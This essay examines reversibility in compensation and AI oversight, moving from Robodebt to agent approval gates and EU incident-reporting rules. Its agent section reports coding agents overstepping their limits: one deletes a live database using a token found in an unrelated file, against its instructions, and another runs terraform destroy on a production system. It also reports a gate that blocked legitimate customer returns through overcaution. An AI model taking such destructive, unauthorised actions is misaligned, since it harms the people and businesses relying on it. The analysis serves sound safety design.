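Robert Goodin's *Theories of Compensation* (1989) distinguishes compensation that replaces the means to a person's existing ends from compensation that helps her pursue other ends that leave her equally satisfied overall. If a woman loses the use of her legs in an accident, a wheelchair and an adapted car are the first kind. A fund for buying paintings might make her just as happy, but she would be living a life she had not chosen. Goodin prefers replacing the means because it lets people carry on with their own plans.

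Repaying lost money replaces the means to almost any end, but the money can arrive too late for the end the person had planned. If the 2,000 dollars was for a course that began in September, or for a flight to see a dying parent, a refund two years later can only pay for something else.

An objection to Goodin is that his distinction depends on how one describes a person's ends. If a tenant loses her flat, the rent for another one replaces her means if she wanted a home, but only offers her something different if she wanted the flat where her children grew up. People also revise their ends. A clerk who loses his job and spends the compensation on training as a gardener may be glad of the change, and it would be odd to insist that he had received the inferior kind of compensation. Still, he is the one who can judge that, and an agent that took away his job expecting him to like gardening would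 be guessing.

### How Robodebt produced its debts

Something close to this happened to several hundred thousand people in Australia. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the federal government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Two Federal Court judgments on the resulting class action describe the system: Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, and Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

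The benefits a person was entitled to depended on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, so the system spread them evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This method, called income averaging, works only for people with steady earnings.

Suppose somebody earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for ten fortnights, loses the job, and then claims benefits for ten fortnights with no income. Averaging assigns her an income of 500 dollars in each of the twenty fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100 (a simplified rule), she appears to have received 200 dollars too much in each of the last ten fortnights. The system therefore calculates a debt of 2,000 dollars, even though she reported her income accurately.

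The system then sent her a letter asking her to confirm or update her income. Unless she supplied enough evidence to explain the difference, it treated the averaged figures as correct. Murphy notes that people often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. The government collected the debts by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds, recovering money from bank accounts and using private debt collectors.

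The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging alone. It had claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of roughly 1,970 dollars each. About 29 tribunal decisions had rejected averaging by the end of May 2017, but the system ran for another two and a half years.

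### What the government repaid

In 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero and began to refund the money. It had repaid 707.9 million dollars by the time of the first class action settlement, which the parties signed that November, and it promised the rest. Further payments followed in two stages:

| Stage | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, mostly in 2020 | 751 million promised | The sums taken |
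| First settlement, approved in 2021 and paid in 2022 | 112 million, including legal costs | In effect, interest |
| Second settlement, approved in June 2026 | 475 million, plus up to 73.5 million for legal and administrative costs | Other financial loss, distress and illness |

These are almost exactly the three things a repayment can cover. The third payment was approved eleven years after the first debts.

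When approving the first settlement, Murphy explained that the refunds had left mainly interest in dispute. Each person's share was calculated from the amount recovered from them and how long the government had held it. After 8.4 million dollars in legal costs, the settlement came to about 14 cents for each dollar recovered. Someone who had borrowed that dollar for two years at 20 per cent, compounded yearly, would have needed 44 cents to cover the interest. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, more than half of the recipients got less than 300 dollars, and a quarter got less than 50.

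Murphy thought the claims for distress were legally weak, partly because he doubted that the government had owed the claimants a duty of care. The roughly 52,000 people who had received a demand but paid nothing got no money because, in his analysis, they had suffered no economic loss.

### What repayment did not undo

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with wide powers to obtain evidence, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023. It heard that officials had told people to borrow or use credit cards to pay (The New Daily, *Robodebt victims told to borrow to pay*, 2022). In one case the demand was for 12,000 dollars. So there were probably real people like the borrower who is 717 dollars short, though the official totals do not show how many there were or how much they lost.

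Some of the damage had little to do with money. The Commission's report found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Many of those who wrote to the court in 2021 described shame at being branded welfare cheats. The Commission also heard of people so distressed by dealing with Centrelink, the benefits agency, that they refused to approach it again even when they were entitled to payments. A refund does not reverse the shame or distress, and people who avoid Centrelink may lose money for years.

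RNZ (2023) reported that the inquiry found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was confident there had been others. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

Nobody can return from death, so it might seem that a return-probability criterion would at least have caught this. Whether it does depends on what one applies it to. Three deaths among 433,000 people is a rate of about 7 in a million. A single debt notice, judged alone, would have a return probability of about 0.999993, and it would still pass at δ = 0.9999 if there had been thirty deaths. If the same risk applied independently to each person, the chance that everyone survived the whole scheme would be

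$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{433{,}000}\right)^{433{,}000} \approx 0.05 .$$

The scheme as a whole would fail at any δ above 0.05, although every notice passed. An automated system that checks its actions one at a time would have sent every notice. Neither calculation accounts for the people who were frightened or ashamed and survived.

### The second settlement

The Commission uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen in 2021. The documents supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two claimants sought to reopen the case, and the government agreed to a second settlement without admitting liability.

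The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes compensation for harms that repayment did not cover. It excludes the debts and the interest on them, because earlier payments had already dealt with those. Claimants can recover other financial losses that the debt helped to cause, up to 20,000 dollars for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss, and up to 50,000 dollars for physical injury or psychiatric illness. Close relatives and partners of people who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness.

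Anyone who doesn't want an individual assessment can take a fixed sum. Beach approved 1,750 dollars, without further proof, for most people from whom the government had wrongly recovered money, because they had very likely suffered at least some stress and inconvenience. Those who had paid nothing can receive 1,000 dollars if they show some other loss, so the settlement also covers harm from demands that were never paid.

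About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), well under half of those who received unlawful demands. One objector to the terms pointed out that claimants had to prove harm from a time when many could not afford a doctor and were unable to keep records. The fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individual ones are due to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

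In Goodin's terms, the refunds replaced means, while a payment for months of dread can only give the recipient something else. Beach approved the settlement as fair and reasonable, but wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for this suffering. The case tests Nozick's answer less directly. He asked what people would fear if they were sure of full compensation, and those who received the letters had no reason to expect any. Their fear shows how bad the demands were, but it doesn't show that they would have been just as afraid if repayment had been guaranteed.

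### Waiting until the dispute is over

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials should not start or continue to recover a debt while it is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly allows it. In *Sampson*, by contrast, the dismissal took effect during the appeal, and the employee had to rely on being paid later.

Waiting to collect a disputed debt can make sense because collecting a false debt may cost the debtor more than a delay would cost the government. Suppose a review of a 2,000-dollar debt takes a year. If the debt is real, the delay costs the government about 80 dollars in interest at 4 per cent. If it is false, immediate collection costs a debtor who has to borrow at 20 per cent about 400 dollars. If a dollar counts the same for both, it is better to wait unless the debt is more than five times as likely to be real as false. Some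 debtors may disappear during the review, which is a reason to collect sooner. Another reason to wait is the distress of paying a debt one does not owe, which is the part of the loss a refund is least able to repair.

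## Letting AI agents act without approval when an action can be undone

Waiting for a review makes sense for a disputed debt, but an AI agent that edits files, runs database commands and sends messages may take dozens of steps in one task. If a person had to approve every step, delegating the task would save little work. Designers therefore look for steps the agent can take alone. Several systems from 2026 use a criterion related to the probability of return, under which the agent needs no approval if somebody could undo the result.

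### From proposed call to decision

A language model cannot change a file by itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software carries the request out. A designer can put a gate between the two. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, describes one that first sorts each call as reversible or irreversible. A reversible call goes through a buffer, which holds the change and can roll it back. For an irreversible call, the gate takes four steps:

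1. It records the request in a log.
2. It asks a "broker" for a decision. The broker may be a person or a written policy that the model cannot alter.
3. If the broker approves, the software performs the call and records whether it succeeded. If a person does not answer in time, the answer is no.
4. It links these records, so that somebody can later check that everything the agent did had approval.

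Metere calls an effect reversible if the software that runs the agent can restore the affected object alone, from a recent snapshot. Edits made through the buffer meet this definition, but emails and edits made any other way do not.

Sorting calls is meant to save human attention. Metere argues that people who receive too many prompts start approving them without reading. He thinks this happens even if only irreversible calls trigger a prompt, so he proposes checking an agent's packages of instructions in advance and skipping the prompt for actions the check covered.

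### Five classes of recovery

*Can You Undo It?*, by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, replaces the two-way split with five Reversibility Classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or keep to an approved budget |
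| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Never act autonomously |

The budget for R2 resembles Canonaco and colleagues' k-bounded reversibility. R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. The agent must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

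The return-probability criterion has no equivalent of the third condition, which rules out a message that the agent deletes after somebody has read it. The third condition also rules out Pain if the victim counts as an outsider who "received" the change. But it doesn't measure harm, since it treats a stranger who glanced at a typing error the same as one who crossed the city because of it.

Outage would also need approval, because R3 includes any change to access, passwords, availability or physical objects. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines these categories with recoveries that need a human. The categories are a short list of things people mind losing, so the scheme already contains a rough judgement of harm.

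Waghmare and Sufi write that they do not use reversibility to replace severity, authorization or field-specific limits. But their suggested rule for R1 is the same for a shopping list and a patient's medication chart, so whoever deploys the agent has to add the distinction.

The program classifies each call by looking up the tool in a registry of 536 tools, and may adjust the class based on the call's arguments. A call with several effects gets the highest class among them, and a call to an unknown tool gets R4. By default, the gate requires approval for calls classed R2 or higher.

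The labels in the registry are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His rating matched the draft label for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. Waghmare and Sufi warn that this match rate is not an estimate of accuracy. Sufi co-wrote the paper, and he mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI system had suggested.

The disagreement is greatest over R1, the only class in which the agent changes something without asking. The sample included all 31 tools with the draft label R1. Sufi gave one of them R1 and put the other 30 in a higher class. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

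### Scores instead of classes

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each proposed action a score between 0 and 1. Their gate uses a hand-written table that records, for each tool, how another tool could undo its effects. An exact inverse scores $w$, the confidence of the person who wrote the entry. An inverse that works only under some condition scores $w$ if the condition holds at the moment and 0 otherwise. A compensating action scores

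$$w\,(1 - w_{loss}),$$

where $w_{loss}$ stands for what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. An action that uses something up for good, or has a side effect outside the system, scores 0. The score of a whole undo sequence is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u) .$$

If undoing a change takes two steps that score 0.99 and 0.855, the change gets the lower score, 0.855. The gate that Kang and colleagues tested blocks any change that scores below 0.80, so it would allow this one. It would block the change if undoing it also required a step that scored 0. Other versions of the gate prompt the user to confirm, or only write a log entry.

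The score combines uncertainty and loss in one number, so it is not a probability of return, although it looks like one. An exact inverse scores 0.81 if the table's author is 81 per cent confident in it. A compensating action with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 gets the same score. Neither score depends on what people go through before the undo. Kang and colleagues say that the score does not measure overall safety.

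They tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six language models. It raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations of business and model. It performed badly in the shop simulation. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods, and the reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Customers undo a purchase they regret by returning the goods, but the gate blocked these returns because they had effects outside the system.

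Even the gains may have little to do with being able to undo actions. In one variant, the gate accepted only exact inverses. The airline's table had none, so the gate refused nearly every change, and the reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Kang and colleagues conclude that their results do not show a benefit beyond cautious refusal, and note that reward does not directly measure prevented harm.

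### One email, two verdicts

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) divides the actions of agents that click and type in ordinary applications into three classes. Clearing an unsent draft is reversible. Sending a mistaken notification is "compensatable" because the agent can send a cancellation. Completing a payment is irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, the paper's system, TaskVM, reverses or compensates for what it can and marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically. Even a simple reversal can fail. TaskVM restored the protected state in four of the six trials that tested whether it could.

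A mistaken email is therefore compensatable for Yang and colleagues, as it was for Zhai and colleagues, but irreversible for Metere, and Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. They disagree about which state the agent has to restore. A correction is enough if the aim is for the recipients to know the right date, but not if the aim is for them never to have read the wrong one. An agent with the first aim might send the email without asking, while an agent with the second would have to stop, even though the same recipients would face the same inconvenience.

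### When the undo does the damage

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when an agent edits a file and the software then undoes the edit. They used four small text files and three methods. The first puts back a saved copy of the whole file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only what the agent did. With four scenarios, this makes 48 observations. The four files always gave the same result:

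| After the agent's edit | Saved copy | Saved copy, only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| No saved copy was available | Agent may not edit | Agent may not edit | Agent may not edit |

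Restoring the saved copy returned the file to its exact starting state in all 12 cases where a copy existed, but it destroyed someone else's work in eight of them. Each of the other methods reached the starting state in only four of the 12 cases and destroyed nothing. A test based on returning to the starting state would therefore rank the only destructive method highest.

Undoing the agent's edit should leave the file as it would be now if the agent had never touched it, which is Krakovna and colleagues' inaction baseline. Restoring the earlier state would also erase a colleague's correction to another paragraph, which the colleague would presumably have made anyway. The merge produces the right version when the two edits are in different places. When they overlap, the software cannot determine what the colleague would have written, so it is reasonable to leave the decision to a person.

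The same thing happened with Git, a program that stores a project's history as a chain of snapshots called commits. The usual undo command worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a contributor had since added another, the command removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so somebody who noticed could have repaired the history. In another test, the agent committed in the middle of a merge. The undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way, although the tool's draft label was R1.

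In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its starting state but also erased the row. A guard that first checked for later changes did not delete the table. When the agent changed a value, the software saved the old one and restored it only if nobody had altered the row since.

Waghmare and Sufi chose the 16 scenarios in these tests to check particular claims. The files were artificial, and no two people wrote at the same moment. The results show that an exact undo can destroy work, but not how often this happens in an office.

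*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct undo is hard to write even when nobody else interferes. It studies agents that modify their own settings and tools. Suppose an agent sets a time limit to 60 seconds. If the limit was 30 before, the undo must restore 30, but if there was no limit, it must delete the new one. As with Canonaco and colleagues' wall painted white, the change overwrites the information the undo needs. In 600 tasks, a language model produced 478 useful modifications with instructions for undoing them, and 197 of these failed a test of recovery from varied starting states.

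Sah and colleagues point out that the test does not separately limit temporary effects during recovery, so an undo would pass even if it shut down a service for an hour.

### A deleted database that came back

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, according to the date in the AI Incident Database. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before the data was recovered.

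The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when a login failed, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and the deletion also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. According to Crane, the agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

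Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

The data could be recovered. Good Morning America (2026) reported that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday and that Railway's chief executive confirmed his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated Monday 27 April, about the recovery. Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix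 that*, says the customer had all its data again.

The records were missing for two or three days, although restoring them took half an hour once the right people were in contact. The probability of return was presumably high throughout, because the off-site copy existed from the start. The rental firms still lost a Saturday's normal business and many hours of work. The saved copy also posed a problem, because restoring Friday's database without a merge would have erased whatever the firms had entered over the weekend.

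A gate could easily have mislabelled the command as reversible. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but the interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Anyone who labelled "delete a volume" based on the website would have called it reversible.

Railway has since given both routes the same delay, which is a real improvement. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so an immediate undo might have limited the disruption to minutes. But under a rule that requires approval only for actions that can't be undone, the delay would also let an agent delete a live database on a busy Saturday without approval, and the rental firms would have no records until somebody noticed. The Reversibility Classes would still require approval because of the clause about availability.

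### When a person is watching

Requiring approval doesn't always prevent an agent from making a destructive mistake. In February 2026, engineer Alexey Grigorev's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the live system behind an online course platform (Fortune, 2026). Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata. The agent said it would run "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything listed in a configuration record. Grigorev saw this and let it continue because he thought the record listed only some duplicates he wanted to remove. But the agent had replaced that record with an older one that listed the live system.

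The deletion removed two and a half years of students' work. Amazon, which hosted the data, found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours. Faster technical support now adds about 10 per cent to his hosting bill. He no longer lets his agents execute such commands, and he runs every destructive one himself.

Asking him whether to run the command would have added little, since he had already seen it and found it sensible. A warning that the command would delete a database with nearly two million student answers might have stopped him. To give that warning, the gate would have to check what the command affects, as well as whether someone could reverse it.

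### Adding severity, time and the people affected

A gate can estimate the interim harm of a mistaken call. If $n$ people are affected, each suffers $h$ units of harm per hour, and it takes $t$ hours to notice the mistake and restore things, the harm is

$$H = n\,h\,t .$$

The table compares a rule based on undoing alone with a limit of 10 on $H$, using made-up numbers:

| Call | Can somebody undo it? | Harm if mistaken | Rule based on undoing | Limit of 10 on harm |
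|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private draft with a saved copy | Yes | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | Act | Act |
| Delete a live booking database, with a 48-hour undo | Yes | 500 × 1 × 2 = 1,000 | Act | Ask |
| Delete an empty test file without a backup | No | 0 | Ask | Act |
| Publish 500 customers' home addresses | No | Grows for as long as people can use them | Ask | Ask |

In this example, the two rules require approval equally often but for different calls. The limit on harm requires approval for the deletion that would shut the rental firms out of their records, but not for the call involving the empty file.

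The rule should still consider whether an action can be undone, because estimates of harm can be badly wrong. In PocketOS's case, the agent said afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An agent relying on that guess would have put $n$ at 0. An undo limits the damage from such an error, and an engineer can test in advance whether it works. A sensible gate would therefore let the agent act without approval only if the action is reversible and the estimated harm is low, or if the action is irreversible but plainly harmless. The estimate should come from the system that holds the data, which can record whether a volume is live and how many people use it.

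This would mean more prompts, and Waghmare and Sufi's data give some idea of how many. They took 1,209 recorded runs in which an agent did ordinary office and customer-service tasks, and counted how often each rule would have asked for approval:

| Rule | Prompts | Prompts per run | Successful runs without any prompt, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every change | 1,895 | 1.57 | 118 |
| Reversibility Classes | 1,904 | 1.57 | 119 |
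| Ask only about high-severity calls | 1,087 | 0.90 | 312 |

Using the classes did not reduce the number of approval prompts compared with asking about every change. The rule based on severity produced far fewer, but the count does not show whether it skipped calls that someone should have checked.

Requiring approval whenever either the classes or the severity rule called for it would have produced at least 1,904 prompts and at most 1,904 + 1,087 = 2,991, or between 1.57 and 2.47 per run. The true figure is probably near the lower end, since a severe call usually changes something and the classes already required approval for nearly as many calls as there were changes. In the registry, only the 31 tools in R1, about 6 per cent of the total, could need an extra prompt, because R0 tools change nothing and the others already need approval. Their share of prompts could be larger, since R1 includes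 common actions such as saving a commit in Git.

Designers can also reduce approval prompts by making more actions reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay. Each such change lets the agent make decisions that a person used to make, so the estimate of harm becomes more important as more actions can be undone.

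## Temporary outages and rules that require irreversible disruption

A designer decides in advance what an agent may do without asking. Lawmakers also have to decide which failures a company must report afterwards, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes this depend partly on whether the damage is reversible. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

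- (a) somebody's death or serious damage to their health
- (b) a "serious and irreversible disruption" to the running or management of critical infrastructure
- (c) an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Critical infrastructure means the facilities, equipment and networks that essential services need, such as substations and water pipes. If an AI system cuts off a city's electricity for two days, the disruption is serious but not irreversible, so point (b) does not cover it.

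### How the European Commission reads the two words

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or power supply, to report serious incidents to national authorities. In September 2025 the European Commission published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* to explain the duty.

The Act sets no threshold for "serious". The Commission's examples are a possible imminent threat to life or physical safety, the destruction of key infrastructure, and disruption in social and economic activities. The last could describe almost any large outage, so "irreversible" narrows the rule more than "serious" does.

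The Commission lists several signs that a disruption is irreversible. They include the need to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available, contamination of water, soil or air, and the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that cannot be reliably reconstructed. The list also includes damage to a rail junction or substation that would take years to repair or replace, or to a satellite, which typically takes years to replace.

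Some of these disruptions are reversible in the strict sense. For example, a substation that engineers are certain to replace in three years has a return probability of 1. The Commission treats its loss as irreversible because replacement takes so long, which amounts to setting a deadline for restoration somewhere between a few days and a few years. The draft does not state the deadline, so a provider whose system causes a three-week outage without physical damage would have to guess whether the outage counts as irreversible.

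Requiring both irreversibility and disruption improves on the return-probability criterion in one respect, because Scratch, which is permanent but disrupts nothing, does not count as a serious incident. Repair could count as one if the cracked wall belonged to a power station and its loss disrupted the supply, because somebody would have to rebuild the wall. Outage does not fall under point (b), however many people it affects.

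A provider must report an irreversible disruption within two days of becoming aware of it, compared with ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. Two days may not be long enough to find out whether recovery is possible. More than 30 hours after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company's founder still did not know whether he would get the data back. The Commission advises providers who are still uncertain to submit an initial report. A provider whose engineers know from the start how to restore a service has no such uncertainty to report.

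### When the duty begins

The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, which surveys developments up to late July 2026, covers guidance on high-risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency, but none on serious incidents.

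The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also delayed the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply six days later. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products such as machinery.

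The copy of the law on the *Article 73* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows 2 August 2026. But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has no practical effect until the rules for those systems begin.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which also uses the words "serious" and "irreversible". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the Code's deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A temporary outage would therefore be reportable if it resulted from such a breach, but might not be if it resulted from an ordinary error.

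The Act is broader where it deals with risks in advance. Its recitals list major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors among the systemic risks of these models, and they do not require the disruptions to be irreversible. A provider may therefore have to assess the risk of a temporary blackout but not have to report the blackout if it happens.

### What else could catch a temporary outage

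The Commission gives "temporary system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction. An outage of an AI system therefore meets the first half of the definition, and whether it meets the second half depends on what it led to.

Harm to health is the most promising ground for treating a temporary outage as reportable. The Commission's examples of such harm include temporary as well as permanent impairment of a bodily function, a longer stay in hospital, and a clinically relevant increase in the length of an operation. Indirect causes also count. If a one-hour power cut puts a man who depends on a breathing machine at home in hospital for two days, the incident is reportable even though both the electricity and the patient recover. Severe pain that passes without treatment is harder to classify, because pain is not among the examples.

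This route protects people only if someone connects the injury to the AI system. A hospital may know that a patient's operation ran late without knowing that a scheduling model at the electricity company caused the power cut, and the model's provider may never hear of the patient.

The Commission reads the point about fundamental rights narrowly, as covering only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, although the point contains neither "serious" nor "irreversible". One of its examples is an AI system that decides which districts lose power during a shortage and systematically picks low-income areas. This would be reportable even if each cut was short, but a longer blackout that hit the whole city equally would not be reportable under this point.

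For property, permanence is one factor among several. The Commission looks for damage that stops the property from serving its purpose and exceeds 5 per cent of the purchase price, and it also considers people's livelihoods and knock-on effects. Vaccines that spoil when a refrigerator loses power would fit this description better than a shop's lost sales. For the environment, the Commission uses a list from EU criminal law that includes reversibility along with the extent and duration of the damage.

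Even an irreversible disruption may not have to be reported under point (b). Under Article 73(9), if another EU law already requires equivalent reports, providers of certain high-risk systems have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission applies this to AI used in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in digital infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same draft, which states that a severe disruption reported under one of those other laws should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. If the exemption prevails, point (b) applies mainly to other kinds of high-risk system, such as a staff-management program that leaves a power station without operators.

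### A reversible harm that the law treats as irreversible

The AI Act handles the same problem differently in Article 7, which lets the Commission add new uses to the list of high-risk systems. Under Article 7(2), the Commission must consider, among other factors, how easy the outcome is to correct or reverse, but outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

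Suppose an AI system wrongly stops a family's benefits for a month, and the agency later pays every euro it owes. If the mistake infringed the family's rights, the Commission cannot treat it as easily reversible. A provider therefore can't use easy repayment as an argument for keeping its system off the list.

This stipulation closes the gap without requiring an estimate of restoration time, and it prevents anyone from using a later repair as an excuse. But it is often false, since a bruise heals, and it puts a bruise in the same class as a death. The two have to be distinguished by the other factors in Article 7(2), such as the severity of the harm and the number of people affected. The rule also applies only to classifying systems. If a listed system causes a blackout, Article 3(49) determines whether the provider must report it, and repair matters again under that article.

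### NIS2 and the UN Guiding Principles

The NIS2 Directive of 2022, one of the laws behind the exemption in Article 73(9), sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, for example by making them unavailable. An incident is "significant" if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable material or non-material damage to others. This definition applies whether or not the disruption is permanent.

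The organisation must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. For some digital services, another EU regulation, from 2024, sets numerical thresholds for when an incident is significant. An incident at a cloud provider is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, so a cloud outage can be reportable without being irreversible. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed changes to NIS2 were still under negotiation in 2026.

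The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, use irreversibility in a third way. A company should judge the severity of its effects on people's rights by their scale (how grave they are), their scope (how many people they reach) and their "irremediable character". The UN human rights office's interpretive guide explains that any one of these can be enough to make an effect severe. An outage that stops a million people from getting medical care could therefore be severe even if the service comes back the next day.

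The guide defines irremediability as any limit on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the harm. Money matters only to the extent that it can help restore them. Under this definition, a refund would not make Robodebt's effects remediable for someone who had become ill with worry.

The Principles also use irreversibility to set priorities. A company that cannot deal with everything at once should start with the most severe effects and those that would become irremediable if it delayed. This is sensible because a harm that is about to become permanent may be more urgent than a graver one that can still be repaired next week. The Principles' weakness is that they are not binding and set no thresholds, which leaves companies plenty of room to call an outage minor.

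### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company makes the underlying AI capability a "Tracked Category", the group that gets its closest attention. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk meets the last condition if its severe harms are "immediately felt" or are inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy them.

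The "or" makes this far more inclusive than the "and" in the AI Act:

| | A remedy is feasible | No remedy is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm felt at once** | Included | Included |
| **Harm felt later** | Excluded | Included |

A sufficiently large version of Pain or Outage would meet the condition, because people would feel it at once. The condition excludes harms that build up slowly and can still be remedied. Suppose bad advice from an AI model gradually drained hundreds of billions of dollars from pension funds, and governments could afford to repay every loss. The harm would be neither immediate nor irremediable, although many pensioners might spend years in poverty before being repaid. The condition also treats a harm as remediable if a remedy is feasible, even if nobody will provide it. The return-probability criterion has the same gap.

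A harm that fails the condition may still be unacceptable to OpenAI. The company can place the capability in a lower "Research Category", and it states that its safety measures also address many less severe harms.

The severity condition excludes many more harms than the fifth condition does. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A blackout that cost 50 billion dollars would not count as severe, whether or not it was reversible.

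This wording still seems to be in force, but it may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It sets a much lower threshold for harm. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to 1 billion dollars of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The definition has no condition about reversibility. When OpenAI published the document in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious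 risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### The CrowdStrike outage

An outage in July 2024, caused by an ordinary software error rather than AI, shows how differently these rules can treat the same event. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Early on 19 July, it sent a faulty update to customers' Windows machines. The update used 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it went outside its permitted memory and crashed the computer.

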